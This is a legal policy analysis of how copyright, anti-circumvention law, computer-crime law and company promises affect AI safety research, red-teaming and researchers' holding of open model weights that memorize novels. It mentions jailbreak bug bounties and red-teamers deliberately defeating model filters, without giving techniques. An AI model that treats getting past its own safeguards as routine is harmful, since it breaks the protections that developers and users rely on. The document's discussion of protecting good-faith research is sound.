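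IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, as saying the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy". The Register suggested that Congress or other agencies might act. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency the Office must consult, had supported enabling the research.

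Supporters welcomed part of the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets it as confirmation that common AI testing techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. This helps red-teamers who work through a chat window, but a court could disagree with the Office, and the reasoning does not change the contracts.

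In the next review, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on October 28, 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption would then last until October 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until December 7 to submit their first evidence. The Office's overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), names only one of these classes, on repair, so it doesn't rule out a new petition for AI research among the other nine.

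### Testing: criminal charges

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Its vague wording has worried researchers for decades, because a company could argue that anyone who breaks its terms of service lacks authorization. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police sergeant who was entitled to use a database did not violate the Act by looking up a licence plate for money.

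In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It took its definition of such research largely from the exemption to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The definition excludes someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

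The policy is an instruction to prosecutors, so the department can withdraw it and a defendant can't enforce it in court. State prosecutors can still bring charges under their own computer-crime laws, and companies can still sue under the federal Act. It is also unclear how much AI safety work counts as a search for a security flaw. Getting a chatbot to reveal another user's messages clearly counts, but getting it to give racist advice may not. The head of the department's computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in 2024 about the value of research on AI trustworthiness, but the letter did not change the policy.

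The policy does not cover copyright claims. If an author sued a laboratory over a novel in its downloaded weights, the suit would rely on a different statute and would not involve a prosecutor.

### Testing: what AI companies have promised

Contracts are the main obstacle to testing hosted models, so the companies that write them can remove much of that obstacle. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed in March 2024 that they do so. The paper reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that the protections for security researchers often didn't extend to people studying harmful outputs. Under some policies, the company alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

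Under the legal part of the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow ordinary rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and someone outside the company would judge whether the researchers acted in good faith. Under the technical part, companies would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts. They could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or at least explain each suspension and offer a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Longpre also appeared at the hearing on the AI exemption, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) transcript.

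One example behind the safe harbor proposal involved research on memorization. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted images from its model that closely resembled frames from well-known films. Developers' promises to protect researchers matter most in cases like this, where the results could help somebody sue the developer.

Companies have since adopted parts of the idea, mainly through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics, but initially admitted only invited researchers. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one jailbreak that got ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical safety questions, but it selected the participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. Google's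 AI bounty programme, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks and harmful content and told users to report them through the products instead. These programmes authorise the tests that a company wants, so they are narrower than what Longpre and colleagues proposed.

HackerOne published a standard promise for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it and to relax conflicting terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. This support may help researchers in court, but it does not prevent third parties from suing them.

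The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they give access to after a model's release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused.

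These promises don't bind copyright owners who haven't made them. OpenAI can agree not to sue a researcher who extracts a chapter of *Harry Potter* from its model, but it can't waive J. K. Rowling's right to sue. The licence for an open-weight model has the same limit, because it gives the developer's permission to use the weights but not the permission of a novelist whose book is in them.

A developer could instead promise to pay if someone else sues a researcher. Microsoft and several other companies already do this for business customers who face copyright claims over a model's output. But Microsoft's September 2023 commitment requires customers to use the filters and other safeguards in its products, so it would not cover a red-teamer who deliberately defeats them.

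### Copies: studying software

Laboratories that hold downloaded weights could gain more from the law on copying than from any rule about testing. The table shows the likely effect of the main precedents if a court held that the weights contain copies of novels. No court has applied any of these precedents to weights.

| Precedent | Downloading | Keeping | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega* and *Connectix* | Good argument for fair use | Good argument while the study lasts | Little help |
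| *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* | Some help | Good argument if the copies are secure | Only in narrow cases |
| EU research exception | Possibly, with lawful access | Possibly, including to verify results | Not with the public |
| US damages relief for universities | No statutory damages | No statutory damages | No help |
| US state immunity | No damages from the state | No damages from the state | No damages from the state |

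The closest American precedent for interpretability is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a game publisher, wanted to make cartridges for Sega's Genesis console, but Sega kept the technical requirements secret. Accolade copied the code of several Sega games and translated it back into a form engineers could read. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because copyright did not protect the functional elements Accolade needed, copying was the only way to get at them, and Accolade had a legitimate reason for wanting them.

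*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended this reasoning. Connectix wrote a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer, and its engineers repeatedly copied the console's built-in software while developing it. The Ninth Circuit declined to penalize the repeated copying, reasoning that a rule based on the number of copies would only push engineers towards less efficient methods.

An interpretability researcher also has to copy an entire file to study how it works, because every experiment loads the model's weights into memory. The researcher usually has no interest in any novel the weights contain, and the resulting explanation of the model doesn't compete with the novel. Accolade and Connectix were both making commercial products that competed with the copyright owner's, so a university laboratory starts from a better position.

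The comparison has two weaknesses. One is the requirement that copying be the only way to learn what the researcher needs. A novelist could argue that the laboratory should instead study a model trained on permitted data, such as Comma. That argument is reasonable for a student learning how attention heads work, but weak for a researcher studying how highly capable models deceive people.

The other weakness is the source of the copy. Accolade worked from games it had bought, while a laboratory would download weights from a developer that had no permission to distribute the novels in them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup accepted fair use for training but did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books for a permanent library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by how the company eventually used them. A laboratory would much prefer Chhabria's approach,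 but even under Alsup's it could argue that it downloaded a model from Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic downloaded the books themselves from pirate sites.

The two precedents apply less clearly to memorization research because it extracts the protected text on purpose. Its aim is still to measure the model, and a paper that reports percentages and a few short passages should be fairly safe, but posting a whole recovered novel as supporting data would not be.

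### Copies: research collections

*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned long-term storage. A group of university libraries had pooled more than ten million scanned works in a searchable collection. A search showed most users only which pages contained a word and how often it appeared. The Second Circuit held that the full-text search was fair use, even though the libraries had to store complete copies of the books to provide it. The court also accepted several copies of the collection because the libraries needed backups and reliable service.

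This helps a laboratory that wants to keep a model for years so that others can check its results. The court permitted complete, permanent copies when the public got information about the books rather than the books themselves. But it also relied on the libraries' security, so HathiTrust's collection is a fairly close comparison for weights on a guarded university server but not for weights on a public download page.

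The Google Books case, decided a year later, addresses sharing more directly. Google gave each partner library digital copies of the books that library had supplied for scanning. The Second Circuit allowed this because the library already had the book, could lawfully have scanned it for the same purpose, and had agreed to keep the file secure. By analogy, one laboratory might be able to send weights to another that could lawfully have made its own copy for the same research. The argument would not extend to posting the weights publicly for anonymous users to download.

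Regulators have set a similar limit for text and data mining. Since 2021, researchers at non-profit universities have been allowed to break digital locks on ebooks and films to build collections for computer analysis. In 2024, their supporters asked for more freedom to share these collections with other universities. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed to let outside researchers log in to a collection on the host university's servers, for independent projects as well as joint work, but it did not let the host send out copies or outsiders download them. The host must also answer reasonable questions about security from authors who believe their works are in the collection.

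The University of Rochester, for example, keeps a collection of films that outside researchers can annotate but not download. A remote service such as NDIF could give researchers similar access to a model. The exemption would not cover that access, because it lifts only the ban on breaking digital locks and excludes computer programs.

Even this limited permission is temporary. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) criticizes large trade associations for trying to narrow or end it at each review. But the Register intends to recommend renewal this time, according to a newsletter from the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026).

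### Copies: the European exception and LAION

Unlike American law, the EU exception for scientific research gives universities, non-profit research institutes and cultural institutions a written right to make and keep copies for text and data mining. Stober and Dornis explain that these institutions can keep the copies to verify results, and that copyright owners can't take the right away by contract or by opting out.

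Whether the exception covers downloaded weights depends first on what counts as mining. The directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis of text and data in digital form to generate information such as patterns. Training a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations seems to fit that definition. The Munich court refused the general mining exception to OpenAI and Suno because copies left in finished weights served no further analysis. A laboratory that downloads the same weights to analyse them can argue that its copies do serve analysis. A court might reply that the laboratory is analysing the model rather than the works memorized in it.

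The second condition is lawful access. Stober and Dornis think the research exception covers even pirated material if it is free to download. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* suggests otherwise, at least for sources that are obviously illegal. Hugging Face is not obviously a pirate site, but downloading a particular model from it could stop counting as lawful access once a court had ruled that the model's weights infringe.

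The best-known case on the exception is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, a German non-profit, built a free dataset of almost six billion image links with descriptions, which developers used to train models including Stable Diffusion. It downloaded each image and used software to check that the description matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures, which LAION had taken from a stock-photo site whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

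The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It held that building a dataset could be scientific research even if the discoveries came later and even if commercial companies also used the dataset. A higher court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 but allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

LAION's victory protects a non-profit that makes copies to prepare research material for others, which is encouraging for groups such as EleutherAI. But LAION published links and descriptions, not the pictures, so the courts did not have to decide whether it could have distributed copies. Releasing open weights raises that question.

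The meaning of "scientific research" in EU law is also uncertain. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* (2026) notes that EU law has used the term for more than 30 years without defining it, and cites LAION as an example of the disputes this has caused. The European Commission has proposed a definition for data protection law that courts might also consult in copyright cases. A broad definition would help, but copyright law would still limit which organisations qualify. A start-up that audits models for a fee would probably have to rely on the general exception, which lets authors opt out.

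The exception is weakest on sharing because it does not let researchers distribute their copies. Germany lets non-commercial researchers share them with a defined group for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work, but only until the work is finished. British law is stricter. It allows copying for non-commercial computational analysis, but giving the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission is an infringement.

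Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, asks for the EU exception to include a right to make research datasets available to the public so that others can reproduce results. The request illustrates how little sharing current law permits. It mentions only datasets and would not obviously extend to model weights.

### Copies: damages at universities

American universities have a further protection if their fair use defence fails. A court must cancel statutory damages if an employee or agent of a non-profit educational institution, library or archive, acting within the scope of the job, copied a work in the reasonable belief that it was fair use. The institution gets the same relief. For a university laboratory whose downloaded weights contained 100 registered novels, statutory damages would fall from at least $20,000, the minimum for an innocent infringer,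 to nothing.

While no court has ruled on research copies of weights, a university could fairly easily defend its belief. It would have more trouble after a ruling that similar copies are not fair use. The relief has several other limits:

- It covers reproduction only, so a university that downloads a model may qualify, while one that uploads its own fine-tuned version gets no relief for distributing copies.
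- An author can still claim actual damages and profits, though these should be small for a research copy, and can ask the court for an injunction.
- Independent non-profit evaluators do not qualify unless they count as educational institutions, libraries or archives. An unpaid student may not qualify either.

State universities have broader protection against damages. Under the US Constitution, people generally can't sue a state for damages in federal court without its consent, and copyright cases must be brought there. Congress tried to remove this immunity for copyright claims in 1990, but the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that the law was invalid.

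The University of Michigan can therefore face much less financial risk than MIT, a private university, for keeping the same file. Unlike the statutory relief, the immunity does not depend on what the university believed or on whether it copied or distributed the work. An author can still seek an injunction against university officials to stop ongoing infringement, and can try to sue the researchers personally. In *Allen*, the Court also left Congress room to pass a narrower law against states that infringe deliberately. Immunity might let a state university keep a model for years without paying damages, but a judge could still close a public archive, so immunity is a poor basis for one.

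### Supply

No American safe harbor for research clearly protects a developer that publishes weights containing copies. Section 1201 treats researchers and suppliers differently. It bans both breaking digital locks and supplying tools made mainly for that purpose, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions only from the first ban. A security researcher may therefore be allowed to break a lock but unable to buy a tool for doing so.

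*Sega* and *Connectix* protected products that reached the public, but those products contained little or none of the original owner's code. A developer could cite these cases to defend a model that learned from novels without memorizing them. The cases offer much less support for releasing a file from which somebody can recover the text of *1984*.

Japan may come closest to protecting supply. Its copyright law allows people to use a work in any way, within necessary limits, when nobody's purpose is to enjoy what it expresses. The words "in any way" could cover distribution as well as copying. Stober and Dornis call the law one of the most permissive systems in the world but add that its scope is still in dispute. The rule does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A developer also can't be sure that nobody who downloads a model wants to read the novels in it.

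### Did safe harbors change what researchers do?

The best evidence concerns the harm that legal risk causes. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had experienced such risk, and eight lawyers and other professionals who support researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades.

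*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had found security flaws and kept them secret for fear of being sued or prosecuted. One of these researchers said that a stranger had offered a life-changing sum for the flaws and for silence. Contract law was by far the most common worry, followed by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and then section 1201 and related copyright rules. This supports the Register's view that terms of service matter more than digital locks.

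The study also gives reasons to doubt that a safe harbor removes researchers' fear of legal action. Participants said the section 1201 exemption did not always settle their concerns, and they worried that improvements based on informal decisions or non-binding guidance might not last. Even a weak legal threat could take up a great deal of their time and money. University lawyers did not always help, and one participant warned that they are there to protect the university. The lawyers deciding whether a laboratory may download a disputed model would have the same priorities.

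Interviews like these can't show how common the problem is, because Park and Thomas looked for people who had run into it. An earlier study by Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams had a similar limitation. They interviewed twenty security researchers. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that the first few suggested others. The interviewees also named section 1201 and the computer-crime law as risks.

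*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) describes the traditional legal risks of security research as better understood and in some respects "considerably improved". The 2015 exemption covered voting machines from the start, and in July 2017 the DEF CON hacking conference invited visitors to break into real ones, which they did within hours. Such an open event would have been much riskier before the exemption. But threats continue, according to *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (Specter, 2026), a request from a computer scientist who tests voting machines and phones. Specter has an interest in renewal, though the petition cites Park and Thomas's study for this point.

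Counts of reported flaws don't clearly show how much legal protection helped. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities added roughly 6,500 entries in 2016 and more than 14,000 in 2017, just after the 2015 exemption took full effect. But the catalogue's managers had also allowed many more organisations to add entries, which probably explains much of the jump. The US Defense Department opened a permanent reporting channel in November 2016, with a promise of legal protection, and had received 50,000 reports by March 2024. The channel clearly attracted researchers, but we can't tell from the figures how much of that was due to the promise rather than to publicity or having somewhere to send a report.

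There is even less evidence on copying. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where researchers needed the copyright owner's consent. This is consistent with the idea that a right to make copies leads to more research, although countries with permissive laws may differ in other ways. The study also concerns copying articles and books for analysis, not holding model weights. Nobody has compared the amount of safety research that laboratories do with and without legal protection for the weights they hold.

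## Which legal rules would keep weights available to researchers, and at what cost to authors?

New weights would be most likely to remain available to researchers if the law protected developers, for example by disregarding memorized text that is hard to extract or by awarding money instead of ordering the weights destroyed. An exemption for researchers alone would let laboratories keep the weights they already have but would give developers little reason to release more. Under each of these rules, authors would lose some money, some control over their work, or both.

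### One model and five novels

Suppose a start-up publishes an open-weight model that has memorized text from five novels, all with registered U.S. copyrights. The model reproduces two of them almost in full when given their opening words. It reproduces only scattered passages from the other three, and only after hundreds of attempts. The five novelists complain after a software company has downloaded the model to build a product and a university group has downloaded it to study how it represents true and false statements.

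If a court treated the file as a copy of all five novels and every defence failed, the start-up would face statutory damages of $3,750 to $150,000, or up to $750,000 if it infringed wilfully. The company and the university could face separate awards. The court could also order all of them to destroy the file. The table shows how other rules might change these outcomes.

| Rule | Company's copy | University's copy | What the novelists get | Developer's likely next step |
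|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only easily extracted text counts | Infringes two novels | Infringes two, unless fair use applies | Damages for two novels | Tests well-known books before release |
| Only outputs count | Lawful | Lawful | Claims against people who extract text | Publishes as before |
| Money instead of destruction | Stays, for a fee | Stays, probably at little cost | Damages or a continuing royalty | Publishes if it can afford the fee |
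| Time to repair after notice | Gives way to a repaired version | Stays only if the rule makes an exception | Less memorized text, but little money | Publishes and waits for complaints |
| Research exemption | No protection | Stays | Claims against the developer and company only | Closes the model or limits it to researchers |
| Deposit with an institution | No protection | Remote experiments replace it | One guarded copy instead of many loose ones | Deposits what the law requires |
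| Collective licence or levy | Stays | Stays | A share of a common fund | Publishes if the fee is affordable |

### Changing what counts as a copy

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in a model's weights only where the text is easy to extract. The start-up could try to meet such a rule by removing duplicates from its training data, testing the model on a few thousand popular books and withholding it if it reproduced any of them. The three novelists whose books remain in the weights only as fragments would get nothing for those fragments, though they could still sue over training or outputs.

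But as extraction methods get better, the company and the university could be holding infringing copies of five novels instead of two. Researchers who improve these methods would thus create liability for their colleagues. Lawmakers could avoid this by judging each model by the methods known when the developer released it, but an author whose novel became easy to extract a month later would then have no claim over the weights.

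Lemley and Cooper would prefer to judge models by their outputs. They suggest that Congress would ideally delete the word "reproduced" from the legal definition of a copy, so that copyright covered only copies that reach people. They think this would exclude models but still cover infringing outputs. The change might not be enough, because the definition also covers works that people can perceive with the help of a machine. A novelist could argue that the weights still meet the definition because a computer can print her book from them.

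Courts could reach a similar result without Congress. The Second and Fourth Circuits have held that data passing through a computer's buffer for a few seconds doesn't last long enough to be a copy, and in 2013 the Ninth Circuit suggested that storing material nobody can access might not infringe. Lemley and Cooper propose extending this reasoning to memorized text that nobody sees, though they admit that weights last much longer than a buffer. Open weights pose a further problem because anyone can download the file and read the two novels. The argument works best for a closed model with good filters, where researchers gain least.

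Under an output rule, both downloaders could keep the file and the start-up would have no reason to change anything. The novelists would have almost no remedy, because they would have to find people who had extracted their books on private computers. Lemley and Cooper also doubt that Congress would improve the law, given its composition and the power of industry lobbyists, and they see a serious risk that reopening the Copyright Act would make things worse.

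### Money instead of destruction

A court can find infringement and still leave the model in use. In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, Samuelson (2024) asked whether courts would stop at damages or order the destruction of models. American judges already have grounds for stopping at damages. Under the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show, among other things, that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the injunction would not harm the public interest.

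A statute could make this more predictable by barring courts from ordering a model destroyed when the memorized works are a tiny part of its contents. The company would then pay the novelists and keep its product. The university might pay nothing, since American law can relieve it of statutory damages. The start-up could afford to pay for five novels, but having to pay for 10,000 might deter it from releasing weights. The rule would therefore need a cap on payments or a fixed fee per book to keep small developers publishing their models.

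The Delhi High Court has reasoned similarly about a hosted service. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court thought an injunction against ChatGPT would harm millions of users and the development of language models in India. Researchers could not make that argument for a model with a few hundred users. They would have to show that the public benefits from what they learn, which is harder to prove.

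Under a compulsory licence, novelists would be paid but could not refuse to have their books used in an AI model. American law has treated songwriters similarly since 1909, letting anyone record a cover of a published song for a set royalty. The comparison is imperfect because a cover is a new performance, while the weights hold the novelist's own words.

### Time to repair the model

A notice rule would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to reduce memorization after an author showed that her novel was in the weights. If the developer published a repaired version in time, it would owe no damages. The hosting site would replace the old file, and the company would have to switch to the new one.

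It makes sense for authors to do the search, since a novelist needs to test only her own book. The repair is the weak point, because unlearning is unreliable. Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who train models usually don't know where a particular text is stored. Ninety days might be enough to retrain a small model, but with a large one the start-up would probably hide the text with further training, which somebody else could reverse.

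A developer that expects a grace period also has less reason to look for problems before release. The law could reserve the grace period for developers that had removed duplicates and run basic tests.

The university has a special reason to keep the old version. Some interpretability researchers are trying to find where models store memorized text, and they can learn more by comparing the weights before and after a repair than by studying the repaired weights alone. A notice rule without an exception for these old copies would take away evidence useful to research that might eventually make repairs work.

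### An exemption for research

Existing research exceptions barely cover weights and allow very little sharing. A purpose-built exemption could let researchers download, alter and keep a model's weights, and pass them to other qualifying researchers, provided that they stored the file securely and didn't use it to read the novels. This would protect the university group but not the software company, so the novelists could still claim compensation from the company.

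The exemption's main weakness is that it would not protect the start-up either. Researchers gain little from a right to hold a file that nobody may lawfully supply. The exemption would therefore have to let developers give weights to verified researchers, who would have to apply and be checked instead of using a public download. Such limits are hard to maintain. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

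The effects of a research exception would depend heavily on who qualifies for it. Creative Commons wants the EU to adopt a broad, mandatory exception that contracts and digital locks cannot override. The exception would cover commercial research so that universities could work with companies. That would help non-profit evaluators and start-ups that audit models, but it could also let our software company claim that its product development was research.

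In the United States, some advocates would rather protect fair use in general, which doesn't depend on who the user is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation in October. McSherry and Noble (2026) explain in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that the brief represents people outside the case, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. A narrow exemption could hurt them if courts inferred that everything outside it was unlawful. The American rule on library copying addresses this risk by stating that it does not limit fair use, and a rule on weights could include the same statement.

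### Deposit with a trusted institution

British publishers must send the British Library a copy of every book they publish, and readers can use deposited ebooks only on library premises. A deposit rule for AI could work similarly. If the start-up had to withdraw its model, a national library or research centre would keep one secure copy, and the university group would run its experiments on activations remotely. The company would get nothing, and the novelists would have one secure copy to worry about instead of thousands of uncontrolled ones.

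Unlike the other rules, a deposit rule could also cover unpublished models. That might help interpretability researchers more than another year of downloads, because the most capable models are closed. Developers would object that a central store of valuable models would attract thieves. The institution would also need many GPUs and a budget to run them.

A compulsory deposit scheme would face a legal obstacle in the United States. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the government could not demand free copies of a small publisher's books under threat of fines, because this took private property without compensation. The objection would be stronger for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, unless the developer received something in return. Protection from destruction orders might be enough, and developers could then choose whether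 to deposit their weights in exchange for it. None of the legislatures discussed below seems to be considering such a proposal.

### Collective licences and levies

If the start-up had known which five novels its model would memorize, it could have licensed them. At the $5,000 per title offered to HarperCollins authors, this would have cost $25,000, assuming the publishers agreed to let it release the weights. But no developer knows in advance which books its model will memorize, or can feasibly work out the full list afterwards. Lemley and Cooper cite Samuelson's view that each book adds such a small and uncertain amount to a model that negotiating a licence would cost more than the deal was worth.

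A collective scheme avoids licensing negotiations. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-functioning licensing market could not cover most of the content used in training, and that existing deals are between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. It proposes that AI developers pay into a collective system under EU copyright and market-access law. The French developer Mistral had already called for a European content levy, so at least one company that publishes weights would accept paying something.

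Whether weights stay available would depend on how the fee is calculated. A charge of 1% of revenue would cost a start-up with $2 million in sales $20,000 a year, while a university that gives its model away would pay nothing. A charge based on the amount of training text would apply to both, regardless of revenue. A revenue charge would make open release much easier, but authors would receive the least from the developers that distribute their books most widely. The licence would also have to cover distribution of the finished model, or the five novelists could still sue over the copies in the weights.

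The money would not necessarily go to the authors whose work was memorized. A collecting society could share it among all its members, and the two novelists whose books can be extracted in full might receive no more than anyone else. Creative Commons suggests a levy that funds the upkeep of open information and gives authors no individual right to payment, so the five might get nothing directly.

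Some economists oppose any licensing requirement. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) estimates that the EU's present opt-out system would preserve €942 billion in additional GDP by 2035 compared with a rule requiring prior permission. Meta financed the research, and the estimate covers only training. The concern that prior permission would give every rights holder a veto is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to a levy, which gives nobody a veto. Biga also argues that imposing mandatory levies at an early stage could stifle the industry that is supposed to pay them.

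### What authors and publishers say

Most of the rules above would limit rights holders' control over their works, and writers' objections are about consent as much as payment. The novelist David Baldacci told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that finding an AI system could imitate his plots felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had created (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). Eleonora Rosati, a law professor, wants a system in which rights holders "can control and consent to" the use of their works (Stockholm University, 2026, *When AI builds on others' works*). She produced a report with the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations, which represents more than 160 bodies that license text and images collectively.

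Rights holders also fear that research releases will end up in commercial products. LAION's free dataset, for example, helped to train Stable Diffusion. In the five-novel case, the university might fine-tune the model and publish the result, which would still contain the novels, and the software company could then use it. An exemption can address this by covering only the university's copy, so that the company would need its own licence or defence. That would protect authors from a company they can find and sue, but not from a leak or from a developer in a country where they can't enforce a judgment.

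Another objection is that free use removes the reason to buy a licence. Stockholm University says IFRRO's survey of its members found a growing market for AI training licences and measurable losses for some groups of rights holders. More than nine in ten respondents agreed that generative AI had already reduced earnings. The respondents have an interest in the answer, and the survey covered generative AI as a whole, not research copies of weights. An interpretability group would probably never have bought a licence for *1984*, so exempting it would cost Orwell's publisher almost nothing. This argument is weaker for academic publishers, because universities are their normal customers. It fails if a company can avoid licences by having a university partner train the model.

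International law limits what legislators can do about either objection. Under the three-step test in the Berne Convention and the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, countries may make exceptions to the reproduction right only in certain special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Supporters of exceptions can cite Szpunar, who concluded that the test does not require a narrower reading of the EU's text and data mining exception. But he reached that conclusion in a part of his opinion that he considered hypothetical, and it concerned training.

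An exemption for secure research copies should pass the test fairly easily, because it is limited and few people would use such a copy instead of buying the book. A rule that let anyone post a file containing two readable novels would be much harder to defend. A fee would help meet the requirement on unreasonable harm, but not necessarily the one on normal exploitation.

### What lawmakers are considering

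The main proposals in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and India deal mostly with training, and none appears to settle whether weights are copies.

In the US Congress, the TRAIN Act (*Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act*) would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out which of their works a developer had trained on. This would be of limited use to the five novelists, because it would show that their books were in the training data but not that the model had memorized them, and with open weights they can already test for memorization. The CLEAR Act would require developers to give notice of the copyrighted works they train on and let owners sue if they didn't, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (February 2026). Three other proposals would create civil liability for training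 on some or all copyrighted material, according to Giella.

A judge is likely to rule on weights before Congress does. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again, and the White House has asked Congress to let the courts decide whether training is fair use. It has also asked Congress to consider a system that would let rights holders bargain collectively without breaking antitrust law. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's position on training.

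The EU is at an earlier stage but is considering a wider range of issues. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the European Commission wanted views by November 3 on AI and on how copyright affects scientific research. A research exemption for weights would fit either topic. A study for the European Parliament (2025) compared an exception, an opt-out, a licensing market and a statutory licence. It favoured the statutory licence, with special treatment for scientific research, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*.

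The European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI in March, and Germany and ten other member states called for new rules on November 17, as Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported. But the Commission has not yet proposed a law.

The British government no longer prefers an exception that would let developers train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out, and it has not said what it will do instead. In October, the chair of the House of Commons culture committee asked in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was responsible for the subject. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training works, and the government answered in August that it would look at best practice as part of a review.

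India has considered the most developed compulsory licence. In December 2025, a government committee completed a working paper on letting developers train on copyrighted works in return for royalties. *A hybrid path* (Narula, 2026) examines this approach as a possible compromise. The committee promised a second paper within two months, but it had not appeared by October, according to *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Delhi High Court took a different view from the working paper and held that developing language models would not be economically viable if training needed licences from many sources. A single compulsory licence might meet that concern, but one that covered only training would not clearly let the start-up publish its weights.

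### Should every model stay open?

A rule that keeps weights available to researchers also keeps them available to people who want to remove a model's safeguards and misuse it. If the start-up's model could help somebody plan a serious cyberattack, the university's interpretability work might not be worth the risk of a public release. Some people who worry about this may welcome anything that discourages open weights, including copyright.

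Copyright is badly suited to restricting dangerous models because the amount of fiction a model has memorized has very little to do with how dangerous it is. A model trained only on public-domain books and scientific papers could give useful help with a weapon, and its developer would owe novelists nothing. Liability would also deter small developers and universities more than large companies, whose models are usually more capable.

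It makes more sense to decide first, on safety grounds, which models developers may release, and then choose a copyright rule for those models. For the others, deposit or supervised access could preserve some of the research without a public download. Lawmakers could also link copyright to safety by offering relief from destruction orders only to developers that had let outsiders test a model before its release. Meta could easily meet that condition, but a university might need public money to pay for the tests.
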